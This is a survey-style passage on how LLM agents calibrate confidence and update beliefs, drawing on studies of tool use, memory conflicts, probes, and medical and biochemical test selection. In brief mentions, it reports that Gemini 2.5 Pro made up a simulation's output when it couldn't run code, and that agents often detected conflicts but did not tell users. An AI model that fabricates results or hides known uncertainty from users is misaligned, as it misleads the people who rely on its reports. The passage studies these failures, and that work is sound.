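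Overconfidence at each step makes an agent's estimate for the whole task too high. If an agent states a confidence of 0.9 at each of four independent steps but is right only 75% of the time, the product of its confidences is 0.66, while its real chance of getting all four right is 0.32. The gap grows from 15 percentage points at each step to 34 for the whole task. In the survey's test on chains of four unrelated questions, the calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains.

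### Overconfidence late in a run

One can ask the agent at each step how likely it is to eventually succeed, instead of multiplying step confidences. The survey includes a test of this method on four models under one protocol. Two answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and two did household tasks. The table shows the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, so a positive number means overconfidence.

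| Model and task | Success rate | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, household tasks | 51.4% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, household tasks | 31.7% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were much too confident near the end, though Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 forecasts. This must be partly because successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going at step 45 are failing. An agent that accounted for how long it had been working would lower its forecast. On the household tasks, the step number alone predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both models. The stated forecasts had an AUROC of 0.53 for Qwen and 0.29 for Llama, so Llama tended to be more confident in the runs that failed.

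On HotpotQA, by contrast, Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs better than the step number did, and for Qwen2.5 32B the two did not clearly differ. Whether an agent's stated forecast is useful therefore has to be checked for each model and task.

An average over all the steps can hide the problem, because underconfidence early in a run cancels overconfidence later. In the survey, recalibrating Qwen2.5 32B's forecasts using all the steps together reduced its calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but hardly changed the overconfidence late in the run.

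A late warning may also be useless. In the household runs where Qwen3.5 9B made a mistake, the first mistake came about a third of the way through on average, and the model's stated confidence in that action averaged 0.86. Only 10% of these runs succeeded, although the model later undid the damage in 60% of them. The survey attributes the low success rate to the steps lost on repairs.

### Evidence tools and verification tools

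*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into two kinds. Evidence tools, such as web search, return outside information that may be irrelevant or wrong. Verification tools, such as calculators and programs that run code, carry out exact operations and report errors.

One study compared three versions of Qwen2.5 3B: one answering from memory, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained by reinforcement learning to use it. The tool was web search for general questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. The study measured each version's average stated confidence on the questions that all three got wrong, so differences in confidence can't be due to the versions missing different questions.

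| Question set and tool | Accuracy: memory | Accuracy: prompted | Accuracy: trained | Confidence when wrong: memory | Confidence when wrong: prompted | Confidence when wrong: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
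| MATH-500, code | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more accurate but more confident in its remaining mistakes. Code made the trained model more accurate and less confident in its mistakes, though its confidence in wrong answers was still far too high, at 0.868.

Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The model may then treat the presence of results as support for its answer. This explanation is plausible, and it would apply to a search for "citalopram 60 mg", which will return pages containing those words.

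But the experiment doesn't isolate the type of tool. The model used search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, and the training method differed too. The starting confidence also differed. On mathematics, the model's confidence in its wrong answers was already about 0.97 without tools, which left almost no room for an increase. The prompted version also fits the feedback explanation poorly, because its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by about 15 points when it used code. Its lower confidence may simply reflect trouble with the tool. A cleaner test would give both tools to the same model on the same questions.

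### A reward for calibrated tool use

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to state their confidence more accurately. They started from the reward that Damani and colleagues used for models without tools, which gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. Under that reward, an answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0 whether it is right or wrong. Training the 3-billion-parameter model with this reward lowered its calibration error on Natural Questions to 0.091, but also lowered its accuracy from 43.1% to 22.3%.

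Their own reward keeps right and wrong answers apart. With *q* for the stated confidence,

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\big(1 - (1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. With both weights set to 1, a correct answer at a confidence of 0.9 earns 1.99, and a wrong one at the same confidence loses 0.81.

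This helps on difficult questions because the new reward gives the model more for improving answers that are usually wrong. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *p* as its confidence, it earns *p*² on average under the older reward and *p* + *p*² under the new one. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore gains only 0.03 under the older reward but 0.13 under the new one. Under the older reward, a model that is usually wrong gains little by improving its answers, since it can do nearly as well by stating a confidence near zero.

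The new reward encourages honesty only if the two weights are equal. In general, the confidence that earns most is

$$q = \frac{\beta_1\,p}{\beta_1\,p + \beta_2\,(1-p)}$$

If wrong answers were weighted twice as heavily as right ones, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best by stating 43% confidence.

Compared with ordinary search training, the new reward reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by 23% to 68%, depending on the model and the question set. ECE fell most, from 0.610 to 0.192, for the 3-billion-parameter model on a set of factual questions it hadn't trained on. On those questions, accuracy rose slightly, from 34.8% to 36.6%, and the AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.763.

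An error of 0.192 is still large. The comparison with temperature scaling is also weak, because they fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it to the model's errors. A fitted temperature might have removed much of the same overconfidence with far less computation, though it couldn't have improved the AUROC. When they used the reward to train an agent that ran code, its ECE on the hardest mathematics problems fell but remained above 0.5.

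### When a tool contradicts memory

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven models the same questions twice, once using only memory and once using only tools. The answers differed on 14.1% of questions for GPT-4o and on 83.2% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that had been adapted for tool use. (They state an average of 49.8%, but the seven rates they list average 39.9%.)

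| Model | Answers differ | Only the tool-based answer right | Only memory right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, adapted for tools | 83.2% | 1.2% | 38.1% | 44.0% |

When GPT-4o was right either from memory or with a tool, but not both, the tool-based answer was the right one 73% of the time. In the same situation, the small Llama model's answer from memory was the right one 97% of the time, probably because the model often chose the wrong tool or gave it the wrong input. Cheng and colleagues list both errors among the causes of conflict between the two answers. The accuracy of a tool-based answer therefore depends on the model as well as the tool, so a clinic can't rely on the manufacturer's tests of a dose calculator to judge how accurate a model will be when using it.

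Cheng and colleagues also showed each model its tool-based answer and its answer from memory and asked it to resolve the conflict. GPT-4o answered wrongly in 41.9% of cases where only the tool-based answer was right and 41.7% of cases where only memory was right. This is not much better than choosing between the two at random, and always taking the tool-based answer would have done better. Warning the models about misinformation lowered the rate of conflict only slightly, while adding retrieved documents lowered it more, from 14.1% to 11.5% for GPT-4o. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

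### Noticing a conflict and reporting it

A newer study looks at what agents do about a conflict during a run. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, define epistemic humility as the willingness to recognise uncertainty, act on it and tell the user about it. They score it with three measures:

1. Identify is how well the agent's intermediate steps show that it recognised a specific conflict or missing fact. The score falls if the agent misses real conflicts or reports them in runs that serve as controls.
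2. Solve is the share of recognised conflicts after which the agent made a new tool call, avoided repeating any call exactly, and finished the task. It doesn't require the right answer.
3. Escalate is the share of wrong final answers in which the agent told the user about a specific disagreement or alternative. A general "please verify" doesn't count.

In one test, the agents received two passages that contradicted each other. In the control version, the two passages agreed and were correct. Accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points lower with the conflicting passages in the four setups tested. GPT-5's accuracy was 3.2% with the conflicting passages and 58.4% in the control.

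The size of that drop is hard to interpret. The control passages contained the answer, so part of the drop comes from losing that help, and Sun and colleagues don't report how accurate the agents were without any passages. Also, if one of two conflicting passages is right, choosing between them at random should give an accuracy near 50%. The agents scored 3% to 7%, which suggests that strict grading accounts for some of the drop.

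The other tests used long research tasks, on questions where the model began with a confident but wrong belief. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web searching, Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code identified most of the conflicts, with an Identify score of 90%. None of its wrong final answers mentioned a conflict, so its Escalate score was zero.

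Sun and colleagues conclude that agents often detect conflicts early but don't follow up. Their evidence for early detection is indirect. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the correct answer most often first appeared in the first tenth of the run. But an agent can come across "40 mg" on a page without noticing that it contradicts the 60 mg it remembers.

They also tried giving the agent a short instruction to consider other conclusions, name any conflict and report remaining uncertainty. The table shows the instruction's effect on MoNaCo, a set of questions whose answers draw on dozens of documents.

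| Model | Escalate, before | Escalate, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16.7% | 44.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator 8B | 38.8% | 38.8% | 30.2% | 11.1% |

For GPT-5, the trade-off might be worth making in medicine. If we treat its accuracy score as the share of correct answers, the instruction reduced unflagged wrong answers from about 69 to about 30 per 100 questions, but also reduced correct answers by seven. A clinic that sends every flagged answer to a pharmacist would probably prefer to use the instruction. For Nemotron, the instruction brought no benefit and a large loss.

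What the study doesn't report is how often the agents warned users about correct answers, because Escalate counts only wrong ones. If GPT-5 also flagged 60% of its correct answers, the warning would tell the pharmacist nothing about which answers to check. (The scores are somewhat noisy as well. The GPT-5 model that graded the runs agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 70% of the Identify samples and 72% of the Escalate samples.)

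### Reading an agent's activations

An agent's internal activations might predict failure better than its words do if they contain information that the agent doesn't report. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested this in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, using two kinds of probe on three open coding models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters. The agents had up to ten turns to complete tasks in a command shell, a database or Python, and automatic checks determined whether they had succeeded.

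Mammen and colleagues compared two probes with token probabilities and with a classifier based on how the token probabilities changed during the run. One probe predicts success from the activations at the end of each action, averaged over the run. The other measures only how the activations change, for example how far they shift after the agent receives feedback.

One of the two probes had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of model and task, at 0.70 to 0.84. For the largest model on database tasks, the probe that averages activations scored 0.842, against 0.743 for the classifier and 0.624 for token probabilities. The probes didn't always have the lowest ECE. In the same setting, the probe had an ECE of 0.055, against 0.018 for the recalibrated token probabilities, another case of good calibration with poor discrimination.

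A probe adds almost no computation. This matters for agents because repeating a 50-step run ten times takes a lot of computation, and may be impossible if the run changes a patient's record. But the main comparison includes neither stated confidence nor repeated runs. Each probe was also tested on the same kind of task it was trained on, and the probes for evidence strength failed when the source of the claims changed. The probe may also be partly predicting a task's difficulty from its wording.

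Oh and colleagues found that measures that need little compute and no training did poorly. They tested them in simulated customer-service conversations, in which GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 handled requests for a shop or a telephone company. They averaged each of three measures over the conversation, two based on token probabilities and one on stated confidence. The AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, and many were close to chance. The highest was for GPT-4.1's stated confidence on the telephone tasks.

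### How much of this has been tested in medicine

Very little of this evidence is medical. The experiments on tool types, conflict reporting, probes and late overconfidence used general questions, mathematics, programming and simulated chores. Cheng and colleagues did include health questions, on which accuracy was lower when memory and tools disagreed, but the difference was smaller than in mathematics. None of these studies followed an agent through a clinical case.

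The closest medical evidence on whether searching inflates confidence comes from Ozaki and colleagues, who tested models on exam questions. Adding unrelated documents to the prompt made Phi-3.5 more confident in its wrong answers, but not Llama 2 70B. This is consistent with searching inflating confidence in some models, but the test did not involve an agent choosing to look for the documents.

Verification tools may also help less in medicine than in programming. An agent can find errors in a program by running its tests, but few clinical answers come with a test that an agent can run. A dose calculator checks only the arithmetic. If an agent takes a 60 mg dose from the old citalopram label and asks how many 20 mg tablets that is, the calculator will correctly return three, even though the label is outdated.

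## Weighing memory against feedback in exploratory tasks

An agent can look up the maximum dose of citalopram on a drug label, but it has to find out what is wrong with a particular patient through a series of questions and tests, each of which reveals only part of the answer. Researchers face the same kind of exploratory task when they search for a better catalyst with money for only fifty experiments.

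In these tasks, the agent's current belief also determines which test it orders next. An agent that gives too much weight to its memory, or to the latest result, misjudges the evidence it has and may then order the wrong test.

### Choosing the next test

The usual measure of a test's value is its expected information gain, which Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, credit to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. It is the entropy of the belief now, minus the average entropy after the result:

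$$\text{EIG}(\xi) = H\big[p(\theta)\big] - \sum_y p(y \mid \xi)\, H\big[p(\theta \mid \xi, y)\big]$$

Here θ is the diagnosis, ξ is the test and *y* is its result.

Suppose a patient has stomach pain, and the correct probabilities are 0.5 for appendicitis, 0.3 for a kidney stone and 0.2 for diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel. An ultrasound detects only appendicitis and a urine test detects only kidney stones. Assume for simplicity that both tests are always right. The gain is then the entropy of the test's two outcomes, which is 1.00 bit for the ultrasound and 0.88 bits for the urine test, so the agent should order the ultrasound.

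Now suppose the agent's memory leads it to give appendicitis a probability of only 0.05, with 0.60 for a kidney stone and 0.35 for diverticulitis. It calculates a gain of 0.29 bits for the ultrasound and 0.97 for the urine test, so it orders the urine test. If the result is negative, Bayes' rule raises its probability of diverticulitis to 0.35/0.40 = 0.88, and it may well stop testing. But the correct probability of appendicitis is now 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. Although the agent applied Bayes' rule correctly, its bad prior led it to choose the urine test over the ultrasound, the one test that would have exposed the mistake.

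The formula also assumes that every question gets an answer. *MoBayes* (2026) keeps a Bayesian model of diseases separate from the language model that talks to the patient. It compared this system with one that chose yes-or-no questions by information gain. The information-gain system stalled when patients hedged or said they didn't know. If a patient can answer only 30% of the time, whatever the diagnosis, a question that would provide 0.97 bits if answered provides only 0.29 bits on average.

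### Predicting the next revision

A rational agent's expected belief after seeing new evidence equals its current belief, because it would already have made any change it expected on average. This is called the martingale property. For example, suppose an agent gives appendicitis a probability of 0.3 and orders an ultrasound that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the patient has appendicitis. It expects a positive result with probability 0.34, which would raise its belief to 0.794, and a negative one with probability 0.66, which would lower it to 0.045. The weighted average of the two beliefs is 0.34 × 0.794 + 0.66 × 0.045 = 0.30, the same as the agent's initial belief.

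He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test. They collect many pairs of beliefs, before and after some reasoning, and fit a line that predicts the change from the starting belief:

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon$$

The slope β₁ should be zero. If beliefs of 0.9 rise to 0.95 on average and beliefs of 0.1 fall to 0.05, the slope is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, which indicates entrenchment. If they move to 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the slope is −0.5, which indicates overreaction.

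A model that never revised anything would also pass, since all its changes would be zero. The property also concerns the agent's own expectations. If a model states 0.9 for claims that are true 60% of the time, good evidence will lower that probability on average, so the slope will be negative even if the model applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The test therefore can't distinguish an overconfident memory from giving new data too much weight.

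### Entrenchment during reasoning

He et al. tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on questions about future events, contested opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. The models reasoned step by step, and GPT-4o rated the belief expressed in each step.

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step on forecasts and 0.103 on opinions. At 0.037, a belief of 0.9 gains about 0.03 per step relative to a belief of 0.1, which can add up over a long chain of reasoning. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking hardly helped. On forecasts, slopes further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores, so the models probably weren't just correcting excessive caution at the start.

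But the models received no new results between steps. The study by He and colleagues examined how models respond to their own reasoning and left outside evidence to later work, so we can't tell from it what a model does with a test result. Its finding is close to that of Mei and colleagues, who saw o3-mini grow more confident in its wrong answers as it reasoned for longer.

### Overreaction to experiments

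In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that do receive results. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 searched seven datasets for the best protein, peptide, catalyst, chemical reaction or solar-cell material. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a batch of 3 to 10 candidates, and the software looked up their measured results and added them to the prompt. The largest dataset had 159,129 candidates, of which a model could test only 100.

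The researchers varied the prompt to measure what stored knowledge adds. One version gave the real chemical names and properties. Another kept the properties but replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1". A "blind" version hid all the chemistry and presented the options as cars, trees and birds.

Compared with the blind version, chemical knowledge was worth about 1.0 batch of experiments, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 2.58, so the benefit could be anywhere from nothing to a quarter of the whole budget. The benefit also varied a lot between datasets. With the full prompt, the models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven datasets. On another, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal in a catalyst) that worked best. No setup clearly beat the average statistical method across all the datasets.

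Akke and colleagues estimated the models' beliefs twice, once by having GPT-5-mini read the models' reasoning and once from the candidates the models chose. The two estimates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76. Besides the slope, they used a test that compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a rational agent, the two are equal on average. Suppose an agent's belief in one of two options goes from 0.5 to 0.9. The squared movement, summed over both options, is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Uncertainty, measured as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, falls from 0.50 to 0.18, which is also 0.32. An agent that jumps to 0.9 and then back to 0.5 has moved 0.64 and removed no uncertainty.

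By both measures, the models overreacted in every round and with every prompt version. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones, as if a few results had replaced most of their earlier beliefs.

Measurement noise can imitate overreaction. If the judge happens to read a belief as too high in one round, its next reading will probably be lower, and a rational agent will seem to back away from its own view. On a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly, the ordinary slope was −0.035. Akke and colleagues corrected this by bringing in the belief from one round earlier, whose error has nothing to do with the errors in the current change:

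$$\text{corrected slope} = \frac{\text{covariance of the change with the earlier belief}}{\text{covariance of the current belief with the earlier belief}}$$

This correction brought the simulated agent's slope to 0.002, while the language models still overreacted. He et al. made no such correction, but noise lowers the slope, so their positive slopes probably understate the entrenchment they found.

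Overconfident memories might explain part of the big first revision, but they can't easily explain all of it. The overreaction was similar with the blind prompt, where the models had no chemistry to be overconfident about.

### Meaning to explore

The models' reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, but the strength of a model's stated intention to explore did not correlate with how new or rare its choices were. The models mostly picked candidates that resembled those already in their prompts. Adding an instruction to explore changed none of the measures.

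Akke and colleagues then removed the list of past results from the prompt. The agent could still use a statistical model that learned from every result, but it no longer saw the results themselves. It then favored uncertain candidates about as much as Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing new options against ones that have already done well.

The experiment also took away the agent's ability to filter the tool's suggestions, which may explain some of the extra exploration. Akke and colleagues think this isn't the whole explanation, because the agent's stated intentions also matched its choices better than before. The extra exploration made no detectable difference to the final results. A wider search helps only if the best candidates lie far from the early ones, and seven datasets are too few to show when they do.

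### A prior of 0.96 that fell to 0.51

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, describe a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them with code, and looks for results that change a language model's mind. It asks the model *n* times (usually 30) whether a hypothesis is true, then asks again after showing it the experiment. If the model answers "true" *k*₁ times before and *k*₂ times after, the system's final belief is

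$$\frac{1 + k_1 + k_2}{2 + 2n}$$

An addition to the paper from February 2026 explains why the software does this sum instead of just using the model's second set of answers. GPT-4o gave the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" a probability of 0.96. After reading 25 statements that supported it and 25 that contradicted it, the model gave 0.51. The formula gave 0.74, the same result it gives for 30 "true" answers out of 30 before reading the statements and 15 out of 30 after.

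Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the model had ignored its prior. That seems right, but 0.74 isn't obviously correct either. If the statements on each side are equally strong, their likelihood ratios cancel and the belief should stay at 0.96. The formula lands about halfway between memory and evidence because it gives 30 answers about the evidence the same weight as 30 answers from memory. The system now makes this weight an explicit setting, but a researcher still has to choose it. Counting the new answers half as much would give 0.82, and counting them double would give 0.66.

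(This is also one hypothesis and one model from 2024, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.)

### When the prompt supplies the numbers

Filbry and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving models all the information required to apply Bayes' rule. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, using made-up names so that models couldn't rely on memory. The prompt contained the prior and the probability of each result for each class. The model chose an experiment, saw the result and stated its updated probabilities, repeating this up to six times.

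Without step-by-step reasoning, the five open models ended up giving the correct class a probability more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent. With reasoning, the three models that supported it stayed close to the exact posterior throughout, and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent. The few remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

In a harder version, no formula gives the exact answer, so the agent has to approximate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint. It made up a simulation's output when it couldn't run code, but with access to Python it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

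Much of the evidence is consistent with the view that the arithmetic of updating is largely solved and the remaining problem is obtaining the prior and the likelihoods. The models in the biochemical study were also reasoning models, but nobody told them how probable each result would be if a given candidate were the best. When Murphy's forecasting system had a language model rate those probabilities, the ratings were so poor that some versions of the system did best by ignoring them.

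Earlier work found that updating improves with model size. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared models' changes in log-odds with the likelihood ratios implied by their own token probabilities. For Llama 3, the correlation rose from 0.66 with 1 billion parameters to 0.74 with 8 billion. But even the largest model in each family changed its log-odds by less than half the amount its own likelihoods implied. The study tested only base models, which have not been trained as assistants, with at most 15 billion parameters.

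Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found problems that better inputs wouldn't fix. Their models played repeated games against an opponent who followed one of two strategies. Probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 70B showed belief updates of about the right size in early rounds and much smaller ones later. The prompt for choosing a move asked for a single line, so this may be the same weakness that Filbry and colleagues saw in models without reasoning. The models also made poor use of their beliefs. Choosing the best reply to the belief decoded from a model's activations would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

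The biochemical study supports the same conclusion. When agents had a tool that estimated both the value and the uncertainty of each candidate, they still chose candidates closer to past ones than the tool's own exploration strategies would have. So a reasoning model can do the arithmetic, but it may lack good inputs, and it may choose the next test badly even with them. Filbry and colleagues' protein task hardly tested that choice because it offered only six experiments.

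| Study | New evidence | Source of the prior and likelihoods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | None, only reasoning | The model | Entrenchment |
| Akke and colleagues | 3 to 10 results per round | The model | Overreaction |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 50 balanced statements | The model | Prior almost lost |
| Imran and colleagues | One short text | The model's token probabilities | Updates too small |
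| Filbry and colleagues, with reasoning | One result at a time | The prompt | Close to exact |

The findings of entrenchment and overreaction may conflict less than they appear to. He and colleagues' models had only their own arguments, while Akke and colleagues' models received new data. A model could easily become more committed to a view by arguing for it, then drop that view when a few results arrive. Rich background knowledge doesn't seem to explain the difference, since models still overreacted when the chemistry was hidden. Settling this would require testing the same models on the same questions with and without new data.

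### Ordering tests for a patient

*MedAction* (2026), a project to train models to order tests, describes diagnosis in the same terms. The true disease is hidden, the agent sees results only for the tests it orders, and its belief is a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A ranked list is easy to read but omits the probabilities needed to calculate information gain. If appendicitis ranks first, its probability could be 0.35, in which case the agent should keep testing, or 0.95, in which case it should perhaps stop.

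*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, is the best-known test of such agents. It turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model has the case file and reveals a finding only on request. If someone orders a test that isn't in the published case, this second model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order.

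| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with Microsoft's orchestrator | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with the orchestrator, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The orchestrator has one model play five roles. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities and updates it after each finding. The second picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests, and the fifth checks for errors. The system matched o3's accuracy at less than a third of the cost, so o3 on its own had ordered many unnecessary tests.

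One would expect this waste from an agent that doesn't calculate how much it will learn from a test. But Nori and colleagues changed several things at once, so the saving may come more from the role assigned to monitor costs than from the probabilities. They instructed the model to update "in a Bayesian manner", but it may not have done so. The doctors' 20% is also a weak benchmark, because these cases are unusually hard and a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist.

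*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) measures how each result changes an agent's belief by asking for its probabilities after every action. In 10 of 12 diseases, the largest average rise in probability came after the test that guidelines use to make the diagnosis. A CT scan added 0.44 in diverticulitis and 0.38 in pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Laboratory tests added 0.39 in pancreatitis. A physical examination added only 0.04 on average across diseases.

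So the agent responded to the right tests. A consistent rise doesn't violate the martingale property, because these averages group patients by disease, which the agent isn't told in advance. To check whether 0.44 is the right amount, one would need to know how often CT scans show the same findings in patients without diverticulitis.

Agents seem weakest at the start, when their beliefs matter most for choosing tests. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study of 21 models. The models were improving at final diagnoses when they had full information, but they did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when they had little. The study came out in April 2026 (HealthDay, 2026), so it covers fairly recent models. A benchmark that scores only the final diagnosis from a complete file would miss this weakness.

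An agent must also decide when to stop. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) assigns that decision to a separate layer of software. After each result, the layer estimates the risk that the current diagnosis is wrong, then accepts the diagnosis, lets the agent continue or passes the case on. It sets its thresholds using cases with known answers, with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. In the stomach-pain example, the layer could reject diverticulitis despite a stated confidence of 0.88 if past diagnoses of that kind had often been wrong. But it doesn't choose the tests, so it can't make the agent order the ultrasound.

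### Script concordance tests

Medical schools test this kind of revision with script concordance tests. The score reflects how closely a person's judgements agree with those of a panel of experts (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*). For example, a question might describe a patient with suspected appendicitis, add that the white blood cell count is normal, and ask whether appendicitis is now much less likely, less likely, as likely as before, more likely or much more likely.

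Under the usual scoring rule, an answer earns the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If six of ten experts say "less likely", three say "much less likely" and one says "unchanged", those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17. The examinee is in effect roughly estimating a likelihood ratio, the quantity that Filbry and colleagues gave their models.

McCoy and colleagues built a version for language models in 2025. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* describes a public set of 750 questions, which came from ten datasets across several specialties, according to PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, often did worse than senior residents, and attributes this to overconfidence. An overconfident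 examinee would tend to overreact to a single finding, answering "much less likely" where most experts answer "less likely".

This is the most direct medical support for the view that models struggle with likelihoods. But the answer key is based on the opinions of a panel of doctors, and nobody has checked it against patients. If the panel overestimates how much a normal white cell count lowers the chance of a disease, a model that judges this correctly will lose points. The questions also supply the new finding, so a good score wouldn't show that a model can choose which test to order.

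### Belief records, separate memory and statistical tools

One proposal is for the system to record a probability for every diagnosis after each result and carry the list to the next step. Filbry and colleagues recommend this partly because models give inconsistent probabilities across conversations. When they asked about related events in separate chats, the probabilities usually broke basic rules, such as adding up to one, in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single chat, Gemma's probabilities broke a rule in only one of 30 scenarios. A written record would carry that consistency between sessions, and a doctor could see when appendicitis dropped off the list and why.

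A record doesn't ensure that the agent acts on it, though. When Sobotka and colleagues put a model's decoded beliefs into its prompt, the model's choices changed a lot, but it didn't reliably earn more reward.

Another proposal is to keep the model's memory separate from the data until software combines them. Akke and colleagues favor this because the results in the prompt seem to crowd out everything else. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) applies the idea to diagnosis. It estimates priors and likelihoods from counts of past patients, then averages the logarithms of the resulting probabilities with those of the language model's probabilities. With two possible diagnoses, if the counts give appendicitis a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it 0.9, an equal-weight average of the log-odds gives 0.79. Averaging makes more sense here than multiplying the odds because both estimates start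 from the same initial description of the patient.

The system also keeps a second set of probabilities for diseases that remain plausible but are not the most likely, and reports them with its answer. In the stomach-pain example, it might answer diverticulitis and also list appendicitis, which could prompt a doctor to order the ultrasound.

Counting patients supplies the missing likelihoods better than any prompt can, but it needs a fixed list of diseases and enough records of each. Rare diseases have few records, and a language model's memory is usually least reliable for them too. Few of the cases that Nori and colleagues used would suit this method.

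The last option is to give the agent a statistical model as a tool and let the agent decide how to use it. In the biochemical study, this moved the agents about halfway from avoiding uncertain candidates to behaving like methods that seek them out. It didn't reliably improve their results, and the agents could still ignore the tool's suggestions and choose candidates that resembled earlier ones.

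Filbry and colleagues argue against controlling the model too tightly. In their tests, reasoning models performed about as well when they did their own updating as they did inside BED-LLM, which fixes much of the probability model from outside. Letting the model do the updating is reasonable where it can also judge how likely each answer is, as it can when the question is whether an animal swims. Patient records can show how often appendicitis occurs with a normal white cell count, which a model may recall only imperfectly. For common conditions, a clinic would do better to take those numbers from its records and use the language model to turn a patient's words into findings. For rare ones, it has little beyond the model's memory and published case reports, so a doctor should consult the belief record when choosing the next test.
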